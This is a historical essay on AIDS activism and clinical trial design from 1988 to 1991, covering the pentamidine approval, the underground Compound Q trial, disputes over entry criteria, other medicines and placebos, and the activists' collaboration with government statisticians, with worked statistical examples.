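The formal report, *Aerosolized pentamidine for prophylaxis against Pneumocystis carinii pneumonia* (Leoung, Feigal and colleagues, 1990), covers up to 18 months of follow-up and lists 22 cases in the lowest-dose group (about 16 per cent) and 8 in the highest (about 6 per cent). These figures are lower than the earlier ones, despite the longer follow-up, probably because the report counted only confirmed cases in people still taking the drug.

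### What a comparison of doses can prove

A trial with no placebo group can still show that a drug works by comparing doses. If pentamidine had no effect, the three groups should have had about the same number of pneumonia cases, however much they inhaled. A difference as large as 22 versus 8 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 such trials. The only other explanation is that the low dose made pneumonia more likely, and nobody had any reason to think it did.

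The comparison cannot show how much better the drug is than no treatment, because the low dose may have given some protection. If it did, the trial understates the benefit of the high dose. A rough estimate requires a figure from outside the trial. Of the 408 participants, 237 had already had the pneumonia, and they had 63 repeat cases within ten months, or about 27 per cent. That is less than half of Sonnabend's figure for patients without preventive treatment, even though about a third of the 237 were on the weakest dose. But most participants also took AZT at some point, and Leoung and colleagues found that AZT gave some protection of its own.

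If the three groups had done equally well, the trial would have shown very little, since pentamidine might have worked at every dose or at none. The New York trial was more likely to have this problem. LyphoMed paid just under $400,000 for 200 people with AIDS to inhale either 100 or 150 mg every week. Even the smaller dose added up to 400 mg over four weeks, more than anyone received in San Francisco, so both groups were probably well protected and a trial of 200 people was unlikely to find a difference between them. According to Sonnabend, who ran the New York trial, the FDA got its evidence on safety from that trial and its evidence that the drug worked from San Francisco.

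Patients found a trial comparing doses easier to accept than a placebo trial, because everyone got the drug. But it still had an ethical problem, because some people in the 30 mg group caught pneumonia that the higher dose would probably have prevented.

### Approval

In February 1989 the FDA allowed wide distribution of inhaled pentamidine before approval, based on the early San Francisco results. Before accepting the New York group's data, FDA officials visited its offices, went through its methods and paperwork, and left satisfied. "Doing good science allowed us to establish our credibility," said Bernard Bihari, a doctor on the group's board. The FDA approved the drug on 15 June.

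Historians describe this as the first time the FDA approved a drug solely on data from community research. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Approves Sales of AIDS Pneumonia Drug* (1989) made the narrower claim that this was the first new drug approved on the basis of a trial conducted largely by practising physicians. The narrower claim is safer because, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, LyphoMed's application also drew on a NIAID-supported study that helped to establish who needed the drug. The FDA was also already familiar with pentamidine, whose injected form had been on the market since 1985.

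The San Francisco doctors also had experienced colleagues. Abrams and Paul Volberding, who directed the AIDS programme at San Francisco General Hospital, were both co-authors of the formal report. The New York group had less standing. Sonnabend told the presidential commission that he did not believe HIV caused AIDS, and Callen shared this view. They were wrong, but the FDA still used their group's data. Whether patients tolerated pentamidine had nothing to do with what had damaged their immune systems, and inspectors could check the records. The group had also sent the FDA its trial plan in advance, so nobody could suspect it of choosing its methods to suit the results.

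In 1988 the presidential commission recommended direct federal funding for community research, and the following year Fauci said the programmes were "totally compatible with the mission of the NIH".

Pentamidine turned out to be the second-best drug. Sonnabend called it "an expensive distraction" from Bactrim, which was cheaper and prevented the pneumonia more reliably. Comparing doses of pentamidine could not have shown this, but the ACTG later tested the two drugs against each other. *A Controlled Trial of Trimethoprim–Sulfamethoxazole or Aerosolized Pentamidine for Secondary Prophylaxis* (Hardy, Feinberg and colleagues, 1992) reported the results. Hannan had told the commission that his group would study treatments that companies neglected as unprofitable, and the group did raise money from the community to test AL-721, an egg extract that many patients were taking. But LyphoMed was willing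 to pay for a large pentamidine trial, and no company had much reason to pay for a trial of a generic pill.

### Compound Q

In April 1989 researchers in San Francisco reported that trichosanthin, a protein from the root of a Chinese cucumber plant, killed HIV-infected cells in the test tube without harming healthy ones. Doctors in China used it to induce abortions and to treat some cancers. AIDS patients called it Compound Q, and some soon imported it and injected themselves at home.

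That May, Volberding began an official safety trial that started with very small doses and was to last at least 18 months. Martin Delaney of Project Inform thought this was too slow and the doses too low to help anyone, so he organised a secret trial with doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. Time's *Guerrilla Drug Trials* describes the preparations. An importer brought 400 doses from China, and a company that made a purified version checked samples without knowing what they were for. The doctors based their plan on an FDA trial of a similar drug, and each volunteer gave his consent on videotape. Neither the FDA nor an ethics board reviewed the plan. Some patients received up to 17 times the dose used in the official trial. Time and the published report both give the number of participants as 51, though another account gives 42.

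Frontline's television report *The Trial of Compound Q* (1990) followed the trial from its first day. Three men with advanced AIDS received the first infusions. Their white blood cell counts rose, which encouraged Alan Levin, the immunologist in charge in San Francisco. After the second infusion, one of the men, Tandy Belew, became confused and had trouble finding words, and another developed a high fever. Levin wanted to stop, but Delaney argued for letting the next group of patients decide for themselves. Delaney said he saw no sign of harm in the blood tests, and Levin answered, "I just see the evidence of harm walking through the door."

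The two men who had most wanted the trial had to settle the question between themselves, whereas an independent board would have decided it in the 1986 AZT trial. One was relying on laboratory results and the other on what he saw in his patients. Their trial went on with healthier volunteers.

Late in June a volunteer named Robert Parr, who had been recovering from a coma, vomited in his sleep and suffocated. The FDA opened an investigation. One of the trial's doctors told the Los Angeles Times (*FDA Probes Underground Testing of AIDS Drug*) that the organisers did not regard the death as a side effect. But the organisers' own report, *A phase I/II study of trichosanthin treatment of HIV disease* (Byers, Levin and colleagues, 1990), attributed mental changes in six patients to the drug. Two of the six fell into comas, and one of those two died of the after-effects.

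According to the same report, levels of p24, a protein from the virus, fell in 10 of the 18 patients who had started with high levels, and CD4 counts rose in some patients. But, as in AZT's Phase I trial, there was no comparison group to show whether the drug had caused these changes. The improvements appeared at every dose, so they did not provide the kind of evidence that had made the pentamidine results convincing. They appeared only in people who had received all three infusions, but this may not mean that more treatment worked better, because the doctors had not chosen at random who stopped early. Belew and the man with the fever had stopped after two infusions because they were so ill.

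### The argument over Compound Q

Volberding said that anyone could hand out drugs, but that it took "a certain amount of discipline to ask questions in a rigorous way". George Annas, a professor of health law, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody could give informed consent to a drug whose risks the organisers had not yet measured. The organisers replied that people were going to take Compound Q anyway and would be safer under a doctor's care. This is a good reason to monitor people who already had the drug, but a weaker one for importing more of it and recruiting new patients at high doses.

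Delaney presented his results in June 1990 at the Sixth International Conference on AIDS in San Francisco. He admitted that he had "stretched the rules" by including people who were taking other medicines, although Time had reported that the organisers asked volunteers to stop taking them. He argued that this was a strength, since patients outside trials also combine drugs, and called his study "the real-world laboratory". Arnold Relman, the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, said on the same panel, "Let's not go back to the days of black magic."

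Delaney had a point about other medicines, and it became part of a wider argument over what trials are for. But it did not address the main objection to his study, which was that it had no randomly assigned groups to compare. The San Francisco pentamidine trial had also let people take AZT, and it had no placebo group either. However, its doctors had assigned the doses at random, so other medicines were unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups.

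Even so, the secret study did not make Delaney an outcast. The FDA wrote to him in August 1989 that he should stop unapproved experiments, but ended the letter by saying that it looked forward to working with him. A former chief counsel for drugs at the agency told Frontline that AIDS activists had intimidated it, so the letter is poor evidence that the study had impressed anyone. The report's publication in the journal AIDS in December 1990 is better evidence. Delaney was among its authors, and it appeared directly before the report of Volberding's official trial, Kahn, Kaplan and colleagues' *The safety and pharmacokinetics of GLQ223 in subjects with AIDS* (1990). That trial gave 18 people a single infusion each and found no lasting change in their CD4 counts or virus levels. One of them had a severe neurological reaction, so the cautious approach had not avoided harm altogether. Volberding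 still thought the secret study a bad idea, but he told Frontline that researchers could not fairly criticise others if they were slowing things down themselves.

In 1990 Delaney told a community forum that it took "a lot longer to come up with answers than I thought before". Lein, who later curated an online exhibition on AIDS treatment for the GLBT Historical Society, thinks activists learned an important lesson about trial design and statistics from the study. Project Inform's next study of the drug had FDA approval. According to Pink Sheet's *Genelabs GLQ223 Will Be Used in Community-Based AIDS Trial*, participants could keep taking other AIDS drugs, but this time the plan randomly assigned them to an infusion every three weeks or every six.

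The manufacturer, Genelabs, reported a larger trial in 1993. It had randomly assigned 148 people already taking AZT to stay on it, switch to the purified form of Compound Q or take both. BioWorld reported five confirmed cases of worsening disease on AZT alone, one on Compound Q alone and five on the combination. The differences were not statistically significant, and Compound Q was never approved to treat AIDS.

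## The argument over trial design, 1988 to 1991

Like Delaney, the Treatment and Data Committee argued that researchers should test drugs on people who were also taking other medicines. It made this point a year before he presented his Compound Q results, in the *National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* that it took to Montreal. The point was part of a general argument about how AIDS trials should work, which the committee had begun in the FDA Action Handbook of 1988, in a section on the people trials left out.

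The Agenda was about fifteen pages long, and the committee revised it in September 1989. In parts that read like a protest leaflet, ACT UP/New York accused the managers of federal AIDS research of caring about "profits, patents and prestige", and demanded full votes for people with AIDS on every committee that ran the programme. The committee argued more practically about trials, saying that researchers wanted data but participants wanted health care, so people would stay away from a trial that gave them no care. By ACT UP/New York's count, only about 7,000 Americans had enrolled in an AIDS trial, less than 0.5 per cent of those infected, and the committee blamed this largely on poor trial design.

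Even researchers who denied that patients had any right to experimental drugs could worry about accrual, the enrolment of participants. Paul Volberding told a conference that year that many trials are "elegant in their design but fail because of limited accrual".

The committee wanted researchers to admit more kinds of people to trials, let them take other medicines, avoid placebos and choose endpoints "well short of death". The demand about endpoints led to a long, separate dispute over surrogate markers, which are laboratory measures used in place of clinical endpoints.

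### Who could join a trial

In 1990 Jim Eigo spoke on a panel at the annual meeting of the Society for Clinical Trials. The panel was later published as Hoth, Finkelstein and colleagues' *Studying treatments for AIDS* (1992). Eigo described a New York site recruiting for a trial of ddI, a drug related to AZT. Researchers there had screened 150 people with AIDS and found 3 who met the entry criteria.

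At that 2 per cent rate, the site would have to screen 5,000 people to enrol 100, even if everyone who qualified joined. If a third of them refused, it would have to screen 7,500. Eigo picked the example to make a point, and other sites may have done better. But the National Academies also concluded that the ddI trial had especially strict criteria, which excluded a large share of people with severe HIV disease.

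A figure like 3 in 150 can result from criteria that each look moderate. Suppose a trial plan has eleven criteria, each of which 70 per cent of patients meet. If the criteria are unrelated to one another, the share of patients who meet all of them is 0.7 to the power of 11, or about 2 per cent. A researcher who adds one more criterion may not notice its effect on the total.

Some of the rules were also poorly suited to the trials. ACT UP/New York objected to trials that admitted only people who tested positive for p24, the viral protein that the Compound Q researchers had measured. Many people with AIDS test negative for it. Mark Harrington told a 1989 conference on trial methods that a worthwhile study was enrolling at a "snail's pace" because of this rule. The rule makes sense if researchers judge a drug by whether p24 falls, since it cannot fall in someone who has none, but it makes much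 less sense if they count illnesses.

Other rules excluded people because of drugs they had already taken. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from a retinal infection but could not enter a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried another drug, which had failed. His roommate had decided to put off all treatment so that he would still qualify when a good trial came along. *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, by the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995), quotes Sutton as saying, "You only get to be a pure subject once." The roommate's decision was rational given the criteria, but it could have harmed his health.

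The largest excluded group identified in the Agenda was people who could not tolerate AZT, which ACT UP/New York put at half of all people with AIDS. Many trials compared a new drug with AZT, so nobody in this group could accept random assignment. The committee proposed an extra arm in which they would all get the new drug. This would have given them treatment and produced some information about side effects, but very little about whether the drug worked, because there would have been no comparable group to measure them against. Randomly assigning them to different doses of the new drug, as the San Francisco doctors had done with pentamidine, would have been a better test of whether it worked.

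### What narrow criteria buy

Researchers had a good reason to prefer similar patients, because a trial needs more participants when their results vary more. By the usual approximation, a trial that measures a drug's effect on the CD4 count needs 16 × (σ/δ)² people in each group for 80 per cent power. Here δ is the difference between the groups that the researchers hope to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary among people on the same treatment.

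Suppose the researchers hope to detect a difference of 25 cells. The standard deviation might be 50 among carefully selected patients and 100 among a mixed group. The mixed trial then needs four times as many participants, but it may still be quicker to fill:

| | Narrow criteria | Broad criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 50 | 100 |
| Participants needed in two groups | 128 | 512 |
| Share of screened patients who qualify | 2% | 50% |
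| People to screen | 6,400 | 1,024 |

The 2 per cent is the only figure here from a real trial, and the result depends heavily on it. If the narrow criteria admitted 20 per cent of patients, the researchers would need to screen only 640 people, and the narrow trial would be smaller and quicker. So the activists had a strong case against criteria as tight as those at the New York ddI site, but a weaker case against selecting patients at all.

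The other drawback of narrow criteria is that the results may not apply to most patients. Volberding told the same conference that broader criteria make a trial less efficient in the short run but make its results more widely useful.

Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor and an authority on clinical trials, had described the two approaches in 1983. Researchers who run what he called pragmatic trials want to know how a treatment performs in ordinary practice, so they include the "messy" variety of patients doctors see. Researchers who run fastidious trials worry that a mixed group will give an unclear answer, so they choose uniform patients and strict rules. According to Epstein, the idea reached the activists through the ethicist Robert Levine, who described it in a 1986 book, and John James, who then discussed it in AIDS Treatment News. The activists could now present their complaint as one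 side of an existing dispute among medical researchers.

Which kind of trial is better depends on its purpose. A small group of similar patients is enough to show whether a drug acts on the virus at all. Anthony Fauci said in 1994 that researchers could establish this much by testing people who lived on Park Avenue, but that they needed a varied group to learn how best to use a drug in different populations. A doctor whose patients have three infections and take ten medicines needs to know what the drug does in those patients. The activists' argument was therefore strongest for the large trials that led to approval, which were the ones they talked about most.

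David Byar, who headed a statistics branch at the National Cancer Institute, also supported them. Trial plans routinely excluded people with abnormal laboratory results. Byar pointed out that doctors would give those people the drug once it was approved, so it was important to find out beforehand whether they could tolerate it. He thought the usual defence of uniform groups was "difficult to justify". Levine came to agree that such blanket exclusions were wrong, and said the problem had not occurred to him until Harrington explained it.

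### Who did join

In 1989 Robert Steinbrook of the Los Angeles Times used the Freedom of Information Act, as David Kirschenbaum had, to find out who was taking part in ACTG trials. New York activists presented a similar count for women in 1991.

| | Share of US AIDS cases | Share of ACTG participants |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino people | 42% | 20% |
| People who injected drugs | 28% | 11% |
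| Women | 9.8% | 6.7% |

Relative to their numbers among AIDS patients, people who were neither Black nor Latino were almost three times as likely to be in a trial as Black and Latino people. This comparison is rough because some trial participants had HIV but not yet AIDS. The activists thought the gap for women was wider than it looked, since the official definition of AIDS missed many women who were ill with HIV.

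Until 1986 NIH routinely barred women who could become pregnant from trials, for fear of harming a fetus or being sued, and many trial plans continued to exclude them afterwards. Some women with AIDS said that researchers had refused them even when they offered to be sterilised. There were also barriers besides the entry criteria. Five of the thirteen cities with the most cases (Houston, Philadelphia, Atlanta, Dallas and San Juan) had no ACTG unit. People also needed transport to the clinic and childcare. Many Black Americans remembered the Tuskegee syphilis study, and in one survey of Black churchgoers, 35 per cent agreed that AIDS might be a form of genocide by the government. White gay men were demanding to get into trials, but changing the entry rules would not by itself persuade people who suspected the government of spreading the disease to volunteer.

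Epstein notes that the activists made two mutually supporting arguments for a wider mix of participants. The first was that if a trial offered a chance of treatment, it was unfair to keep that chance for one group. The second was that if doctors would give the drug to everyone, researchers should test it on a group that resembled everyone. Researchers who did not care about fairness still had to answer the second argument.

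The argument about data has a limit, however, because a mixed trial measures a drug's average effect across its participants and does not by itself show that the drug works in each group. Suppose a trial has 300 people in each arm, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that halves deaths from 14 to 7 per cent. If a fifth of the participants are Black or Latino, each arm has 60 such people, and the chance of detecting the same effect among them alone is only about one in four. The trial will likely produce no clear finding for that group, even if the drug works just as well for them.

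In 1991, researchers at Veterans Administration hospitals reported that AZT appeared to work differently in white and minority patients, and newspapers announced that the drug might have racial limits. The trial had included too few Black and Latino patients to draw reliable conclusions about either group, so the researchers had combined them into a single "minority" category. Ron Johnson of New York's Minority Task Force on AIDS called the method "sloppy". A Howard University specialist nevertheless said he would tell his Black and Hispanic patients that they now had to decide for themselves whether to take AZT.

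Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's reviews of antiviral drugs, raised a more basic objection. Patients differ in countless ways, and she saw no reason to assume in advance that race and sex were the ones that would change how a drug worked. She was right that a trial cannot be large enough to examine every subgroup. That is a reason not to promise separate answers for each group, but it doesn't justify leaving any group out.

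### Other medicines

ACT UP/New York complained that private doctors were giving their patients drugs to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia while federal trials still denied them to participants. The group wanted every participant to receive these drugs, and wanted trial plans to be updated whenever the standard of care changed.

The companies and researchers who restricted concomitant medication worried that another drug might interfere with the one under test, and that if a participant fell ill, nobody could be sure which drug was responsible. But a rule against other drugs can force people with many infections to give up one treatment to get another. Rebecca Smith, a member of ACT UP/New York who worked closely with the statisticians, told of a man who believed that AZT was holding back his dementia. He wanted to enter a trial of a drug to save his sight, but his doctor told him he would have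 to stop taking AZT. Smith said he was being asked to choose between "his vision and his sanity". With her support, he asked whether there was any medical reason not to take both drugs, and whether anyone had studied them together. He eventually entered a new study that alternated the two.

Byar answered the first worry by arguing that random assignment already deals with other medicines. Suppose 200 people join a trial and 80 of them take a drug to prevent pneumonia. If chance decides who gets the experimental drug, about 40 of the 80 will end up in each arm. More than 95% of the time, each arm will have between 33 and 47 of them. The pneumonia drug helps both arms about equally, so it can't explain a large difference between them. The same reasoning applies to age, diet and any other differences among participants, including those the researchers haven't thought to measure.

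This was already normal in cancer research. Susan Ellenberg, who had moved from the National Cancer Institute to head NIAID's AIDS statistics branch in 1988, described the practice in the FDA's *Interview with Susan Ellenberg* (2004). Cancer patients in trials kept getting their usual treatment, and the researchers asked whether adding the new drug made them better off overall. She thought this was also more useful to know, because doctors would prescribe the drug to people who took other medicines.

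Byar's argument has limits too. Randomisation balances what people are taking when they join a trial, but not what they start taking later if the treatment itself affects their choices, as it would if people on placebo felt worse and looked for something else. Researchers also can't tell from randomisation which of two drugs caused a rash. And as Joseph Sonnabend had acknowledged, preventive drugs leave researchers with fewer infections to count, which slows a trial.

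The National Academies found that federal trials at first prohibited alternative therapies, but many participants used them anyway without reporting it, and researchers gradually stopped enforcing the rule. Epstein adds that some people lied to get into trials. Rules meant to produce clean data were therefore leading to inaccurate records.

Secret drug-taking does the most damage when people on placebo get hold of the drug under test, or of another that works equally well. In the following invented example, 20 per cent of untreated people would die during the trial and the drug cuts this to 10 per cent:

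| What participants do | Deaths in drug arm | Deaths in placebo arm | Difference | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the plan | 10% | 20% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 40% of the placebo arm secretly take the drug | 10% | 16% | 6 points | about 490 |
| In addition, 20% of the drug arm stop taking it | 12% | 16% | 4 points | about 1,180 |

In the second row, 60 per cent of the placebo group take nothing, and a fifth of them die. The other 40 per cent take the drug, and a tenth of them die. That makes 12 plus 4, or 16, deaths for every 100 people. The drug's measured benefit is then little more than half its true size, and the trial has to be more than twice as large to detect it. If the researchers kept to 200 people in each arm, their power would fall from 80 per cent to about 43 per cent, and they would be more likely than not to miss a drug that halves deaths.

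Researchers can't solve this problem by leaving the cheaters out of the analysis. The people who look for another drug may be the sickest, or the best informed, and without them the two arms are no longer comparable.

Allowing other medicines solves only part of the problem. If participants can take a pneumonia drug openly, they have no reason to hide it, and researchers can record who takes it. But if they can take the experimental drug openly, the trial no longer has a placebo arm. To keep one, researchers had to offer a trial that participants were willing to stick to. Smith thought that when people broke the rules, "that means they're not buying in, on some level". The AZT investigator Douglas Richman objected that researchers were not "completely out to lunch", and that their nurses spent all their time with patients and heard what they disliked. Both could be right, since many investigators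 knew about the complaints but treated them as a matter of managing difficult patients, while the activists saw them as evidence of a fault in the design.

### Placebos

ACT UP/New York's Agenda called placebo trials in AIDS a "medically-sanctioned form of Russian roulette". Besides this ethical objection, the committee gave a practical one. Participants who feared they were on placebo took other drugs, which obscured the results. Researchers then enrolled more people to compensate, so the trial took longer and put more people at risk. The last table shows that this reasoning is sound.

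The committee's alternatives were less convincing. It proposed comparing a new drug with the standard treatment if one existed, and otherwise testing new drugs against each other. As with the pentamidine doses, a tie would leave researchers unsure whether both drugs worked or neither did.

A trial comparing two drugs can also need far more people than a trial of one drug against placebo. Suppose again that 20 per cent of untreated people would die during a trial, and that two new drugs would reduce this to 12 and 10 per cent. A trial of the better drug against placebo needs about 200 people in each arm. A trial of one drug against the other needs about 3,800 in each arm, because their death rates differ by only two percentage points. With only 200 in each arm, researchers would probably find no difference between the drugs and would not know whether either worked.

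ACT UP/New York thought drugs for opportunistic infections (OIs) were an easier case, because "subjects either develop the OI or they don't". It is easy to see whether someone has caught pneumonia, but a patient who stays well on a preventive drug might have stayed well without it.

Mathilde Krim proposed another alternative, which was to compare new patients with the records of earlier ones. Bruce Burlington of the FDA said that the agency did accept such comparisons, but that a company had to show that the earlier patients were a fair guide to what would have happened to the new ones without the new drug. This was very hard with AIDS because doctors were diagnosing it sooner and treating its infections better every year, and the groups of people getting it were changing.

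Byar told the activists that a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to a clear answer, and so "in the patients' best interest, whether they realize it or not". He added that this was true no matter how many signs they painted. The invented figures show why he said so and why the activists resisted. The placebo trial needs 400 people instead of 7,600, so it could finish much sooner, and everyone outside it would then know what to take. But 40 of the 200 people on placebo would die, compared with 20 on the drug, for a benefit that would go mostly to people outside the trial.

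Eigo at first believed that AIDS researchers never needed placebos, but at a panel in 1991 he said that he now saw their value in some situations, when a short trial could quickly settle something important. Taking a placebo for a few weeks to learn whether a drug relieves a symptom is very different from taking one for 24 weeks while researchers count deaths. Ellenberg told the FDA that comparing a new drug with a placebo alone is unthinkable when an effective treatment exists for a deadly disease, but that most drug trials are for headaches, rashes and other conditions where waiting for treatment doesn't kill anyone.

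When the activists accepted controlled trials as the way to choose treatments, they also committed themselves to whatever a good control required. A slogan against all placebos could bring people to a demonstration, but it was much harder to defend in a meeting with Byar, who could calculate how many people each alternative would need.

Eigo had meanwhile proposed a different standard for an acceptable trial. At the 1989 conference on trial methods, he said that every arm of every trial should address "a question of real importance" to people with damaged immune systems. Enough of them would then see each arm as a reasonable treatment option and enrol. This standard allows a placebo, provided that patients don't know which option is better and want to find out, and that everyone gets good care in other respects.

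This is a version of equipoise that depends on the patients' uncertainty instead of the doctor's. The 1986 AZT trial would probably have failed the test, because hardly any patients would have chosen the placebo. A trial that adds either a new drug or a placebo to standard treatment could pass if patients suspect that the new drug's side effects outweigh its benefits.

The weakness of Eigo's test is that patients can be sure of something that is wrong. Many people with AIDS were convinced in 1989 that Compound Q worked. If their conviction had ruled out a comparison group, nobody could have shown that they were probably mistaken. The test is a good guide to whether a trial will fill up and people will follow its rules, but a poor guide to whether a treatment still needs testing, so activists and researchers had to talk before a trial began.

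### Ellenberg and the Statistical Working Group

Ellenberg came across the Agenda in Montreal. The men handing it out wore muscle shirts and earrings and had "funny hair", and she was almost afraid to go up to them. She took a copy and was soon scribbling in the margins.

Ellenberg's accounts of her notes on the Agenda have changed. In the 1990s she recalled that most of them expressed dismay at how much the activists had failed to understand, although she found the document sensible in many places and was surprised that researchers were not already working that way. In 2004 she told the FDA that "most of the things they said were very sensible". In a 2024 profile, The Cancer Letter's *Susan Ellenberg started out as a high school math teacher*, she remembered thinking that the activists "should be our partners, not our enemies". The earliest version is probably the most accurate, since people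 tend to remember a successful collaboration as smoother than it was. It also fits the Agenda, which was strong on entry criteria and other medicines and weaker on placebos. Peter Staley recalled in POZ (2014) that the document "wowed the researchers in attendance".

Ellenberg took the Agenda back to a group of government statisticians who had been meeting to discuss AIDS trials. Satya Dubey, a statistician at the FDA, had suggested the meetings, and the group came to be known as the Statistical Working Group. Ellenberg said she had never been to a meeting like their discussion of the Agenda. According to Byar, people were so excited and disagreed so widely that anyone watching through a window would not have believed they were statisticians talking about how to run trials.

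With Fauci's consent, Ellenberg then invited activists to join. The group met four times a year alongside the ACTG's meetings. In the FDA interview, she recalled that it grew from 20 or 25 people to more than 100 within a couple of meetings, and that those attending included doctors and the Harvard statisticians who analysed the ACTG's trials. The activists could raise an idea and hear straight away what was wrong with it. Ellenberg told The Cancer Letter that researchers adopted many of their ideas, and that the activists listened when the statisticians explained why others would not work.

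Byar did much of the explaining. Harrington and Ellenberg both remembered him as the person who brought the two sides together. He had no patience with fools, whether activists or researchers, but he would go over the logic of a controlled trial until his listeners understood it. He was a physician who had taught himself statistics. He was gay and had AIDS, and he died of it in August 1991.

### What the statisticians already believed

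The activists and the statisticians agreed almost at once on entry criteria. Ellenberg recalled that the activists were angry because people could not get into trials, while the statisticians worried that the results would not apply to anyone outside the trials. More generally, she said, "what the activists wanted pretty much was what we wanted too". Smith said that statisticians had been trying to say many of these things for years before the activists said them from a different point of view.

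The activists did not invent most of the reforms they later got credit for. Cancer researchers already admitted varied patients to their trials and let them take other drugs. Statisticians had the theory, and they thought the doctors who ran AIDS trials followed "overly narrow and unimaginative" rules because those doctors did not fully understand the principles behind them. But the statisticians had not persuaded the doctors. The activists supplied pressure and facts that a statistician could not derive from theory, such as which trials people would refuse to join and which rules they would break.

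Some researchers feared the result would be worse science. Donald Abrams, whose own group had run the San Francisco pentamidine trial, told a community forum in 1990 that researchers "may never be able to study anything again". Michelle Roland of ACT UP/San Francisco conceded that the trials she wanted would be harder to analyse, but argued that trials were messy anyway and that it was better to know where the problems were.

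The statisticians did not agree to loosen standards of evidence in general. In April 1990 Green, Ellenberg and colleagues published *Issues in the design of drug trials for AIDS*, a report from the working group's discussions. Smith, listed under the Community Research Initiative, was one of its nine authors. They considered wider eligibility and simple "low-tech" trials, but wrote that the epidemic made valid comparisons "more important, not less so".

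A longer list of proposals followed in the New England Journal of Medicine that November. Byar, Schoenfeld and colleagues (1990), in *Design considerations for AIDS trials*, set out the reactions of some twenty statisticians to the Agenda itself. On several points they came close to what the activists had asked for, often with a condition attached:

| Activists' demand in the Agenda | Statisticians' proposal in 1990 |
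|---|---|
| Start Phase II while Phase I is still running | The phases could run at the same time, with random assignment extended to Phase I |
| Give people who can't tolerate AZT an arm of their own | Randomise only people for whom no treatment is obviously preferable |
| End the exclusion of whole groups | Admit more kinds of patients, since doctors will offer the drug to all of them |
| Let participants have up-to-date treatment for infections | Let participants who develop an infection join a trial of drugs against it as well |

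The first row shows how the bargain worked. ACT UP/New York had complained that at least two years passed between a promising test-tube result and the start of a trial to find out whether the drug worked. The committee saw no need to find the highest tolerable dose if a lower one was already known to be safe. This saves time, but a good drug may fail its trial because the lower dose is too weak. The activists also wanted quick pilot trials in which everyone knew what they were taking. The statisticians accepted the need for speed and proposed more randomisation in return, so that even the earliest patients would provide a fair comparison.

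Byar and colleagues also discussed factorial designs, which suit people who want to be in more than one trial. Suppose researchers want to test an antiviral drug and a drug against pneumonia. They randomly assign 400 people to four groups of 100, which get the antiviral, the pneumonia drug, both or neither. To judge the antiviral, they compare the 200 people who got it with the 200 who did not. Half of each 200 also took the pneumonia drug, so it affects both groups equally. They judge the pneumonia drug the same way, using the same 400 people. Two separate trials of the same power would need 800 people in total. The method works less well if one drug changes the effect of the other, and giving people neither drug is acceptable only where no good treatment exists.

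Byar and his co-authors ended their paper by calling for patients and their organisations to help plan trials. In the same journal that autumn, Thomas Merigan, an ACTG researcher at Stanford, wrote that every arm should be as good as the best available care, that nobody in a trial should go without treatment for opportunistic infections, and that entry criteria should be as broad as the science allowed. Merigan's first condition is close to the test Eigo had proposed the year before. Byar said colleagues found his own paper unexciting because they already knew it all. He replied that there was "plenty of evidence that if they knew it, they weren't using it".

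In the trials that followed, AIDS researchers broadened entry criteria and let participants take more medications alongside the trial drugs, but the mix of participants changed much less. The National Academies reported in 1993 that sponsors and community leaders now publicly supported wider access, but that there was little sign that groups other than gay men were joining in appreciable numbers. NIH could pay for research but had no mandate to provide health care, and the agencies that paid for health care did not plan around research. That December, Harrington (1993) wrote in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research* that many of the activists' original criticisms of ACTG research "remain relevant", and that new problems had appeared, some of them caused by the activists' own victories.

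## Why researchers began to listen, 1989 to 1991

By the autumn of 1990 David Byar was asking researchers to let patients help plan trials, and Thomas Merigan was praising their "partnership" with patients' advocates. Few AIDS researchers would have said this two years earlier. Anthony Fauci told the Washington Post in 1989 that the activists had begun with "a blanket disgust with us", which was mutual, but that much of their criticism had proved "absolutely valid". On this account, researchers listened because the criticism was good. But AIDS trials were also short of volunteers, more than a thousand demonstrators had besieged the FDA in October 1988, and the Reagan and Bush administrations already wanted faster drug approval.

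### Four routes to credibility

Epstein defines credibility as the power to win support for one's claims, to have others accept them as authoritative, and to be seen as someone who can speak for science. Scientists usually get credibility from degrees, a track record and a university post. Most of the activists had none of these, and Epstein describes four ways they made up for it.

Epstein thinks the activists' most important tactic was learning the language of medicine. Researchers' own norms oblige them to answer a sensible argument, whoever makes it. The activist Brenda Lein went to meetings with a Mohawk, seven earrings in one ear and a ratty jacket, and could see people dismissing her as a street activist. When she spoke and clearly knew the subject, they usually took up her points, even if reluctantly. Fauci told Epstein that some activists had no idea what they were talking about,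 but that others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

The activists also presented themselves as the voice of patients. This claim was open to challenge because activists, people with AIDS and trial participants were overlapping but not identical groups. Donald Abrams, an AIDS researcher who was himself gay, asked what right the activists had to represent the gay community "when I'm also here". Michelle Roland of ACT UP/San Francisco later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Epstein argues that the claim succeeded because researchers believed it and also believed that the activists could bring hundreds or thousands of people into the streets.

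Third, the activists combined moral and methodological arguments, saying for example that a more varied group of participants would be both fairer and more informative. Finally, they took sides in existing scientific disputes. When they asked for broader entry criteria, they could cite the Yale professor Alvan Feinstein on pragmatic trials, so anyone who disagreed with them also had to disagree with him.

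Epstein's account explains how people without credentials could win an argument with scientists. It shows less clearly how much each method contributed, because he studied a movement that succeeded and that used all four at once. The campaign for parallel track, a scheme to give experimental drugs to people who could not join the trials, illustrates how the methods worked together.

### How Delaney turned the access argument round

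Doctors had long been able to get unapproved drugs for dying patients. From 1962 until the early 1980s, according to *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991), a doctor telephoned the FDA, which usually agreed if the manufacturer would supply the drug, the patient consented, and there was some reason to think the drug was neither a fraud nor a poison. The system favoured patients whose doctors knew which drugs were under study. In 1987 the FDA issued formal rules for a "treatment IND", a permit to treat patients with an investigational new drug. Activists complained that the rules required almost as much evidence as full approval, so patients mostly got a drug only after its trials had finished.

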